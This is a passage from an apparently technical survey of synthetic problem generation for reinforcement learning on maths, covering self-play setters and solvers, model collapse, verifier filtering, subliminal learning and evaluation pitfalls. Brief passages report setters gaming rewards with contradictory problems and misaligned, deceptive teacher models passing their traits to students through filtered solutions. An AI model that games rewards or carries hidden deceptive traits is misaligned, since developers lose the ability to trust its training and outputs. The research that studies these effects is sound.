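R-Zero's repetition penalty applies only within the current batch, so the setter can reuse an exercise that earned rewards two rounds earlier without being penalized. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, a different team from R-Quest's) addresses repetition both within a batch and across rounds.

Consider two problems:

> A farm has 10 chickens and rabbits with 28 legs in total. How many rabbits are there?

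> A car park has 10 motorbikes and cars with 28 wheels in total. How many cars are there?

Both problems have the answer 4, and the same short program solves them. R-Diverse uses a separate model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to turn each problem into such a program, with general variables in place of rabbits and cars. An embedding model then compares the programs. The code doesn't have to be correct, as long as it keeps the structure of the solution.

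The system stores the programs' embeddings from all earlier rounds and penalises a new problem if its similarity to the closest old problem exceeds 0.5 or its average similarity to all old problems exceeds 0.25. The penalty is half the sum of the two excesses. A problem with a closest match of 0.9 and an average of 0.35 loses 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, which is half the maximum difficulty reward. To help the solver retain old skills, the system takes 30% of its training problems from earlier rounds.

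R-Diverse reports an average of 52.6% on seven maths tests for the 4-billion-parameter model after five rounds, compared with 49.1% for R-Zero. The 8-billion-parameter figures are 56.5% and 54.7%. R-Quest rebuilt R-Diverse from its published description and found a much smaller advantage, with 49.8% for R-Diverse and 49.1% for R-Zero. The rebuilt system may miss details that matter, but the lead is clearly sensitive to the set-up.

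R-Diverse's reward also does not check that a problem has an answer, so a setter can earn it by continually producing new contradictory problems. Comparing solution methods therefore addresses only the repetition that Li, Huang and colleagues found.

### Bringing in material from outside the loop

Other developers allow outside data. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has the setter write questions from documents in a large collection, and the solver answers them without seeing the documents. If a document gives 1986 as the year a comet last appeared and 76 years as the time between appearances, the setter can ask when it will next appear and take 2062 as the answer. The facts come from outside the model, although the setter can still misread them. A large collection also supplies new subjects, which a setter working from one fixed prompt has to invent.

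R-Few, introduced in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), uses a small number of human-written examples to guide the setter and mixes human data into the solver's training. The paper attributes the stalling of R-Zero and Absolute Zero to the model reinforcing its own mistaken beliefs and to its questions drifting toward what it already knows. Human examples should slow both processes, though they don't show whether any particular new problem is sound.

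The repairs also depend on other models to different degrees:

| System | Source of the answers | Other models used | Largest model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Solver's vote | None | 8 billion |
| Absolute Zero | Python | None | 14 billion |
| VHG, integrals | Setter, checked by algebra software | A DeepSeek model for the setter's first examples | 4 billion |
| VHG, general maths | Setter, checked by models | The same, plus DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 as judges | 4 billion |
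| R-Diverse | Solver's vote | A 7-billion-parameter code model and an embedding model | 8 billion |
| R-Quest | Solver's vote | GPT-5.6-Sol for the starting data | 4 billion |

Only VHG's general-maths version needs a much stronger model throughout. This makes it less useful for a developer whose solver is already among the strongest models, because no better judge is available. R-Quest needs the stronger model only once, but its solver learned what counts as a valid problem from GPT-5.6-Sol. The R-Quest experiments don't test whether a model could learn this from its own judgements or from human labels.

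Most of the evidence comes from models with about 4 billion parameters. Larger models may write fewer contradictory problems and vote more accurately, and R-Zero's larger models declined later than its smaller ones. But larger models may also be better at finding problems that exploit a weak judge. Among the systems that rely on voting, the longest run with a larger model is R-Diverse's five rounds at 8 billion parameters, and R-Zero's collapse at 4 billion became severe only after the fifth round.

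## What a model inherits when other models write its training data

R-Zero's performance began to decline after a few rounds of training on problems and answers that came entirely from copies of one model. A weaker form of this concern applies to any pipeline that relies only on related models, because it is unclear what the data can add to what those models already contain.

Strictly speaking, when a model generates its own training data, only chance can add new information, because the software draws each token at random from probabilities the model already assigns. Such data can still be useful. Suppose a model solves a problem in four attempts out of ten and gives six different wrong answers in the others. A vote selects the right answer because it is the most common. Training can then make the model give that answer nearly every time, even though the vote added no new fact about mathematics.

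When models train on data written by other models, that data may lose variety over repeated rounds, preserve mistakes that all the models share, or pass on traits of the generating model that are unrelated to maths.

### Losing variety by resampling

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) define *model collapse* as a degenerative process in which the output of each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. The models lose rare material first. Eventually their output varies little and hardly resembles the original data.

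This can happen even if every model imitates its training data perfectly. Suppose a training set has ten problems: five on algebra, three on geometry, one on number theory and one on combinatorics. A model learns these shares exactly and writes ten new problems, using the shares as probabilities to pick each topic at random. The chance that none of them is about number theory is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If that happens and the next model trains only on the new problems, the topic can never come back. The chance that number theory has disappeared is 51% after two rounds and 60% after three.

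Number theory shrinks by chance in some runs and grows in others, so its expected share stays at 10%. If the process continues for long enough, though, all ten problems will be on one topic, with a 50% chance that it is algebra, the same as algebra's original share. A larger set delays the loss of whole topics but doesn't protect rare items. A trick that appears once in a set of 10,000 problems still has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round.

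Shumailov and colleagues also tested real models, which add errors of their own. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on a standard text collection, then trained each later version on text generated by the previous one. Later versions became worse at predicting the original text. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly, although those models also trained for twice as many passes over their data.

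### Keeping old data or filtering new data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that new data replaces old data. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous set, the error on test stories rose from round to round. When the researchers added the new stories to everything they already had, the error stayed level or fell. (The "original" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the starting data was itself synthetic.)

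Their calculation for linear regression shows why. If each round's data replaces the last, every round adds one unit of error, so ten rounds add ten units. If the data accumulates, round i adds roughly 1/i² units, so the total is about 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Replacing the old data with a larger set each round helps less, because round i adds about 1/i units. The total is then about 2.93 after ten rounds and has no upper limit.

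*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that mixing real and synthetic data doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This and Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result can both be true, because *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixture with the same amount of purely real data, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error keeps growing. A model can be permanently worse than one trained only on real data without getting worse every round. *Position* (2025), a position paper on these disputes, adds that keeping a fixed share of real data is sufficient to avoid collapse but not necessary. When data accumulates, the real share falls towards zero and the error still stays bounded. The result on accumulation is more relevant to a developer who has run out of human-written problems, since they can't choose the purely real set.

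Neither result fits RLVR closely, because both concern models that learn to imitate their training data, and an RLVR solver doesn't learn to imitate problem statements. Many problem sets are also only one generation away from human-written seeds. The theory applies better to a setter that trains on its own output, as in the first version of PromptCoT, and to self-play methods such as R-Zero, which writes a new problem set each round and has no original problems to keep. Even there, the setter's rewards are a more likely main cause of repetition than chance. A few exercise types came to dominate within five rounds of 8,000 problems, much faster than random sampling would produce.

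Filtering is another way to avoid collapse. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied a simple classifier that trains on synthetic labels after a verifier has removed some of them. If the verifier keeps a share φ of the right labels and ψ of the wrong ones, training succeeds as long as the original share of wrong labels is below

$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

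To learn the correct rule, the classifier in effect needs right labels to outnumber wrong ones after filtering. With a verifier that keeps 90% of the right labels and 30% of the wrong ones, this happens when fewer than 75% of the original labels are wrong. If 60% are wrong, the verifier keeps 36 right and 18 wrong labels out of every 100, and the classifier learns the correct rule. If 80% are wrong, it keeps 18 right and 24 wrong labels, and the classifier learns the opposite rule.

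The theorem assumes unlimited data, two possible labels and errors that don't depend on the problem. The last assumption is the least realistic for maths. If a verifier always accepts solutions that omit the empty set, more data won't cancel the mistake, even if a large majority of all answers are right. A more capable verifier isn't always better. When Feng and colleagues filtered news summaries written by Llama 2, selecting them with the stronger Llama 3 led to worse results than selecting them with Llama 2 itself.

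Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied many rounds of filtering by a verifier with a consistent bias. In their regression model, the estimate moves towards the value the verifier is biased towards. Suppose the true value is 10 and the verifier is biased towards 10.5. An estimate that starts at 12 improves, while one that starts at 10.2 eventually gets worse, and both end at 10.5. A stricter verifier changes how fast they get there but not where they end. In experiments with images of digits and with a small summarisation model, early gains also levelled off.

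Yi and colleagues distinguish their setting from RLVR, where training maximises a reward rather than recovering the true distribution of the data. But the same limit should apply when a judge model grades the answers, because the solver can learn to give answers the judge accepts, even where the judge is wrong.

### The gap between solving and checking

A model can improve from its own judgements only if it is better at recognising a right solution than at producing one. The size of this advantage depends on the problem. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some work, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. To check that dominoes can cover a 3 × 10 board in 571 ways, however, a model more or less has to count the ways again.

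Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 solutions right. When it checks its own solutions, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. That leaves 32 right and 12 wrong, so 73% of the accepted solutions are right. If training on them raises the model's accuracy to the same 73%, another round with the same checker raises it to 92%. A checker that accepts right and wrong solutions at the same rate leaves accuracy at 40%, however many it rejects.

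The example assumes that the checker's mistakes are random. Repeated mistakes limit accuracy, as they do with voting. If, on one problem in ten, the model keeps producing the same wrong argument and accepting it when it checks, accuracy can't rise above 90% without an outside check.

Feng and colleagues measured a gap of this kind in a small model that predicts the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Its first-choice answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of the matrices, and at least one of its 50 best candidates was that close for 60.4%. But when the model chose among those candidates by its own probabilities, accuracy was 19.2%, so it could produce many more right answers than it could identify. Probability is a crude way for a model to judge its own answers, though, and a model that writes out its checks might do better.

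Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (not the team that tested contamination detectors), looked for a sign that a self-play loop has run out of new material. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's problems and answers. They then measure how much worse it predicts the next round's text. With ℓ as the average loss per token under the model trained on round t − 1, the *learnable information gain* is

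$$C_t = \ell(\text{round } t) - \ell(\text{round } t-1).$$

If the small model fits the earlier round exactly, the gain C is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rounds, which measures how far their distributions differ, plus the change in entropy, which measures variety. Suppose 75% of the old problems are algebra and 25% are geometry, and only the topic matters. A new round with the same mix has a gain of zero, and an even split has a gain of 0.40 bits. An all-algebra round has a gain of −0.40 bits because it contains only the topic that was already common.

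In a 15-round run of R-Zero, the gain reached zero in round three. Accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round four and fell to 28.9% by the end. The average number of different correct solution paths in eight attempts at a problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4 over the same period. Four other signals, including the variance of the rewards and the variety of the wording, gave no clear warning. In the six methods Wang and colleagues tested, the gain fell below their threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping at that signal raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a point below the average for each run's best round.

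This makes the gain a useful stopping rule, but it measures new text rather than new knowledge, so a contradictory problem in unfamiliar wording raises it too. A gain of zero also doesn't prove that the model has learned everything it could from the earlier rounds. In Wang and colleagues' system, adding outside problems that resembled the model's failures modestly raised the maths average, from 53.6% to 55.7%.

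A training loop with few outside sources can still improve a model a good deal before progress stops. *SynCo* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different team from both earlier Yang papers) trained a setter and a solver together. The setter's instructions include a summary of the solver's recent failures, and a verifier removes malformed or inconsistent problems. Qwen3-8B's average score on eight maths tests rose from 72.4% to 78.7%, compared with 75.9% when the setter stayed fixed. The gains could come largely from the model learning to solve reliably what it already solved occasionally, which doesn't require new information.

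### Traits that pass through correct solutions

A varied problem set with correct answers can still pass on unwanted traits from the model that wrote it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the lists. The student named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before.

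The same effect appeared with *misaligned* teachers, which gave harmful or deceptive answers to ordinary questions. A student trained on such a teacher's maths reasoning could become misaligned, even after a filter had removed every solution with a wrong answer.

Such a filter accepts many ways of writing a solution. Two correct solutions to the problem about Janet's ducks might begin "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" and "She uses 7 eggs, so 9 are left". A trait can slightly change how often the teacher writes one or the other. In Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation, a student that starts from the same parameters as the teacher and learns to imitate its output also moves towards the teacher in other respects.

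Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, give figures for competition maths. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give bad medical or sports advice, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. They tested the student on medical and sports questions and counted answers that were coherent but misaligned:

| Model | Misaligned answers |
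|---|---|
| Original model | 6.7% |
| Misaligned teacher | 83.3% |
| Student trained on the teacher's answers to MATH problems | 25.6% |
| Student trained on its answers to varied everyday prompts | 57.6% |

Maths prompts passed on much less of the trait than everyday prompts did, even with six times as many examples. Another experiment trained the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to each token of the official MATH solutions, which the teacher did not write. After this training, 21.8% of the student's answers were misaligned. Checking the text for errors can't prevent this, because the trait comes from the teacher's probabilities.

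Useful abilities can spread in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated questions, and a student trained on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%. So if a teacher has had extra maths training, some of a student's improvement may come from the teacher's general habits, regardless of which problems the teacher solves.

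The effect depends strongly on how closely the models are related. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small Pythia models, some of which differ only in their random starting weights or in the order of their training data. They used number lists and compared each student's preference for the target animal with that of control students:

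| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer can therefore happen without a shared base model, but it is then usually tiny. Exceptions include one student in the last group that gained 61 points.

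Other attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect in Qwen and found a weaker one in Gemma, but almost none in Ministral. For some animals, Qwen chose the animal less often after training on lists from a teacher that was supposed to favor it.

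*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the trait often disappeared if the system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, changed after training. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with its training prompt and 12.9% with no prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. The paper attributed the effect to LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

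*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that studied verifiers) disputes that last conclusion. After training on about 26,000 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest LoRA adapter named cats 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. But full training also passed on the preference when the student had far more data, and Tang and colleagues observed transfer with full training too. A developer with millions of solutions from one teacher therefore shouldn't assume that full training is safe.

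Most of these experiments use SFT or have the student match the teacher's probabilities. RLVR gives traits less opportunity to pass from teacher to student, because the solver writes its own text and a reference answer such as 18 contains very little information about the model that produced it. A judge's scores can contain more. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used GRPO to train models on lists of numbers or invented syllables, and the reward was the probability assigned to each list by a judge made to prefer a particular animal. The student picked up the preference in 17 of 48 settings, but the effects were small, and they detected none when the judge came from another model family. They didn't test rewards based on matching a final answer.

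A model can also pass on a preference by selecting data that it didn't write. In a method called logit-linear selection, a model with a planted preference ranks pairs of existing answers, and a student trains on the highest-ranked pairs. Feng, Springer and colleagues found that the preference could reach the student this way. A model that only filters solutions could in principle have a similar influence, although nobody in these studies tested that on maths problems.

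### Where new information comes from

The remedies for shared mistakes and inherited traits both involve something outside the group of related models. The main sources differ in what they add:

| Source | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether a proof is valid | The formal statement may not match the intended problem |
| Code execution | The result of a calculation | The program may misread the problem |
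| Documents | Facts and subjects the setter might not think of | The setter may misunderstand them |
| People | New ideas, corrections and audits | They are slow and expensive, and also make mistakes |
| Independently trained models | Different habits and errors | They still share some mistakes |

Proof checkers and code are the most reliable of these, but each verdict gives at most one bit of information, and only when the solver passes half the time. At a pass rate of 10% it gives 0.47 bits, and at 99.9% about 0.01. A loop with a perfect checker can still stall if the setter doesn't find new problems of suitable difficulty. VHG's gains on integrals shrank quickly after the first round.

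A filter that compares only final answers would also let solutions with invalid reasoning into the SFT data. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial word problems for which a program can verify every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of those solutions had no arithmetic errors but used the wrong quantities or relationships.

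Documents and people can supply unfamiliar subjects and new ways to set a problem, which a checker can't. They also help keep the problem set varied, especially if the developer retains the original human-written problems in every round.

A model from another company is easier to use on a large scale. It makes somewhat different mistakes and is less likely to pass on hidden traits. But its independence depends on how its developer trained it. A different brand name is weak evidence of independence, because two companies may use the same open base model or train on solutions from the same teacher model.

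## Testing whether the problems improved the model

A set of generated problems can have variety, correct answers and outside checks and still help a model no more than existing problems would. If a model's score rises from 50% to 58% after training, part of the rise may come from the extra training, the filters, a better prompt or luck.

### Comparisons that isolate the problems

The invented scores below show how a developer could separate these explanations:

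| Training | Score | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| None, original prompt | 50% | – |
| None, best prompt and settings | 53% | The first score was too low |
| A few unrelated problems | 54% | Almost any training would help |
| More training on the seeds | 55% | The developer only needed to train for longer |
| Problems from a plain request, same setter and filters | 56% | The setter and the filters did the work |
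| Human-written problems, filtered the same way | 57% | Any suitable problems would do |
| The new set | 58% | – |

The headline gain is 8 points, but the new way of writing problems adds only 2 points over a plain request, and training on the generated set gains 1 point more than training on human-written problems. These differences are meaningful only if every run uses the same starting model, number of problems, training steps, rollouts per problem and response limit.

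Equal scores are not enough to make two starting models comparable. Mao and colleagues found two saved versions of OLMo-2 that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic problems. With the same training and correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

The comparison with unrelated problems is useful because training on them can also raise maths scores. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on just eight graph puzzles, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21 points. If a new maths set raises this model's score by 25 points, the mathematics in it might account for only 4 of them.

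Developers also need to test the untrained model properly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported lower starting scores than official or standardised tests had given. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in those tests. *Spurious Rewards*, for example, reported a starting score of about 49% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured 64.3% in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Using the higher score would reduce the 29-point gain that *Spurious Rewards* reported for correct labels to about 14 points.

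That calculation assumes that better testing would leave the trained model's score unchanged. A reader objected that it might raise the original and trained models' scores equally, in the discussion of *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, the forum version of the same analysis. The researchers agreed that someone should retest all the models in the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained ones hadn't been released. So the analysis shows that the reported gains are unreliable, but not how large the true gains are.

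*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a benchmark's training set gave nearly the same score as training directly on its test set. This is another reason to add a control test in a different style.

### How precise a score is

A test score varies with the choice of problems and with the model's luck on each attempt. With m problems, n attempts at each and a true pass rate pᵢ on problem i, the standard error is

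$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\operatorname{mean}\bigl(p_i(1-p_i)\bigr)}{n}\right)}.$$

More attempts per problem shrink only the second term. Suppose a model scores 50% on 30 AIME problems because it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. The standard error is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, however many times it repeats the test. If it solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the standard error is 9.1 points with one attempt per problem and 7.3 points with 64.

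Comparing two models on the same problems is more precise than testing them on different ones, because an unusually hard problem tends to lower both scores. If the difference between their pass rates has a standard deviation of 25 points across problems, the standard error of the average difference is 4.6 points with the 30 problems in one year's AIME and 0.8 points with 1,000 problems. A true gain of 3 points would be hard to distinguish from noise on the AIME but fairly clear on the larger test.

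Chance in individual attempts also has a large effect on scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, and scores on the 2024 AIME varied by up to 15 points between runs. Moving the same model to different hardware changed its score by up to 8 points. They recommend at least ten runs on small tests, though even that may leave a few points of noise. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports a 4.6-point difference between repeated tests of one model on the 2025 AIME, with eight attempts per problem.

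Many published gains disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues retested models that other teams had built from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. The Open-RS project had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the retest, its first model scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, against 28.7% for the original DeepSeek model. Only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the tests, reaching 37.0% on the 2024 AIME.

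Retesting one trained model doesn't measure how much scores vary between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs that fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and differed only in the random seed. They scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a wider spread than any change to the data or method produced. The variation was much smaller in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), where scores averaged over six maths tests had a standard deviation of about half a point across three training seeds.

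As a rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d requires about 16s²/d² training runs per set, where s is the standard deviation between runs. For a 3-point difference, that means about 34 runs if s is 4.4 points, as in the Greek experiment. If s is half a point, one run is enough, but estimating s takes several. With too few runs, the ranking can depend on the seed. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) reports that a new training method scored 8.6% on AIME problems to GRPO's 7.6% with one seed, but 8.2% to GRPO's 8.7% with another.

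### Pass@1 and pass@k

Most papers report *pass@1*, the chance that a single attempt is right. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model gets c of n attempts right, the standard estimate for that problem is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With two right answers in eight attempts, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

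Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that models trained with RLVR did better with one attempt at maths, programming and image problems, but the base models they started from overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model, without RLVR training, led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses explain little of this. When the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. They concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent, whereas learning from a stronger teacher's solutions can add new ones.

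In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from. Problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points to the trained model's score on any test. Yang also examined 121 cases where only the trained model had solved a physics problem. The original model solved 87 of these problems when given 56 more attempts. In another 22 cases the difference disappeared when both models tried again, and in nine the answers differed only in form, which left three cases where the difference held up.

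The crossing curves are weaker evidence than they look. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Chen Yang, 2026) tested nine public models for a statistically supported early lead followed by a later loss. Only one narrowly qualified, and none did after correction for the number of tests. On 1,060 new contest problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, two 1.5-billion-parameter models did fall behind, but two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss.

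Chen Yang also found that training affects equally hard problems very differently. Before training, one model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one 105 times and the other not at all. Across the models, most hard problems became easier, and the fall in pass@k at high k came from the 2% to 3% of problems where the model had settled on a repeated wrong answer. Pass@k can therefore fall even when the model has improved on other problems.

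*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* argues that the usual way of training causes the fall. A problem solved once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost 100%, so more training on it can't raise that figure but can make the model's solutions less varied. In one run, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training only on problems the model failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult tests.

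For synthetic problems, it may be more useful to ask whether training teaches a model to combine skills. Results on this question conflict. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Yuan and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it had only used separately. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports no improvement on chains of three to five tasks unless the model had first seen two-task chains in SFT. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora trained models to reach a target number by arithmetic, and the models learned to build expressions with structures they hadn't practised. But in *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where a problem needed a new strategy.

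Training on problems that combine skills seems to work best. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on single skills didn't reliably carry over to combined tasks. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on linked pairs of problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4%. These results favour synthetic sets that require a solver to combine skills, though chaining known problems is very different from coming up with a new idea.

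A higher pass@1 is valuable in itself, since users usually want one correct answer. To show that training added a new ability, a developer would have to find problems that the original model fails to solve in hundreds of attempts, confirm that the trained model solves them repeatedly, and read the solutions.

### Saved versions, model families and response limits

Developers save many versions of a model during training. Suppose ten of them are equally good and their measured scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest measured score will on average be about 3 points above the true one. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), reporting the best version instead of the one at a fixed point in training added an average of 1.7 points for the new methods and 2.0 for the methods they were compared with. *AIPO* (2026) describes a safer rule, which is to set aside part of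 the training data and choose the version that scores best on it, in the same way for every method.

Results from one model family may not carry over to another. Training on the eight graph puzzles raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21 points, but Llama 3.1 8B's by only 9. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that conflicting findings about reinforcement learning depend on how well a model already suits the task. Two Qwen models of different sizes are therefore a weak test of a new problem set, particularly if both had extra maths training.

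The response limit can also make a model look better at reasoning when it has only learned to finish sooner. Shan Yang attributes 82% of the change in scores at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens to how often the models finished. On a group of problems where training seemed to help at 4,000 tokens, the original model scored 44% and the trained model 68%, but the original model reached 80% when the limit was 64,000 tokens. Yang advises comparing the two models at or above the limit used in training.

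The opposite can happen after SFT on a teacher's long solutions. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a test in which AI agents train other models, one model ran out of tokens on 78% of its answers to AMC problems, so its low score is weak evidence of the quality of the problems it trained on.

### A checklist for a new problem set

The right-hand column applies the checklist to MagicBeanStalk, whose developers ran most of the comparisons above.

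| Question | MagicBeanStalk |
|---|---|
| Which models wrote, answered and judged the problems? | Five teachers, including earlier models from the three companies whose models judged the results |
| How many entries are faulty, and who checked? | Three models all rejected 8% of a sample, and at least two approved 80%; a check by people would be stronger |
| Could the seeds or new problems overlap with the tests? | The seeds come from open collections, so both need a search for semantic duplicates |
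| Does the set beat filtered existing problems? | Yes, by 69.8% to 67.0%, but the sets differ in size |
| Does it beat a plain request and more training on the seeds? | Yes, by 69.2% to 63.9% and 65.3%, with roughly equal numbers of problems |
| Does the gain survive a longer response limit? | Mostly not: it falls from 8.3 points to 1.5 when the limit doubles |
| Are there enough test problems and training runs, and who chose the saved version? | A 2.8-point lead over existing problems is small enough to depend on all of these |
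| Does it help another model family? | DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 5.5 points, but without the rival sets for comparison |
| Does the model solve new problems or solve old ones more often? | Average scores can't settle this |

These answers support the fairly narrow claim that, for gpt-oss-120b with a short response limit, MagicBeanStalk's problems are probably better training data than its seed problems or problems generated from a plain request. The evidence that they improve the model's mathematics when the limit is long enough for it to finish its response is much weaker and comes largely from one small set of hard problems.
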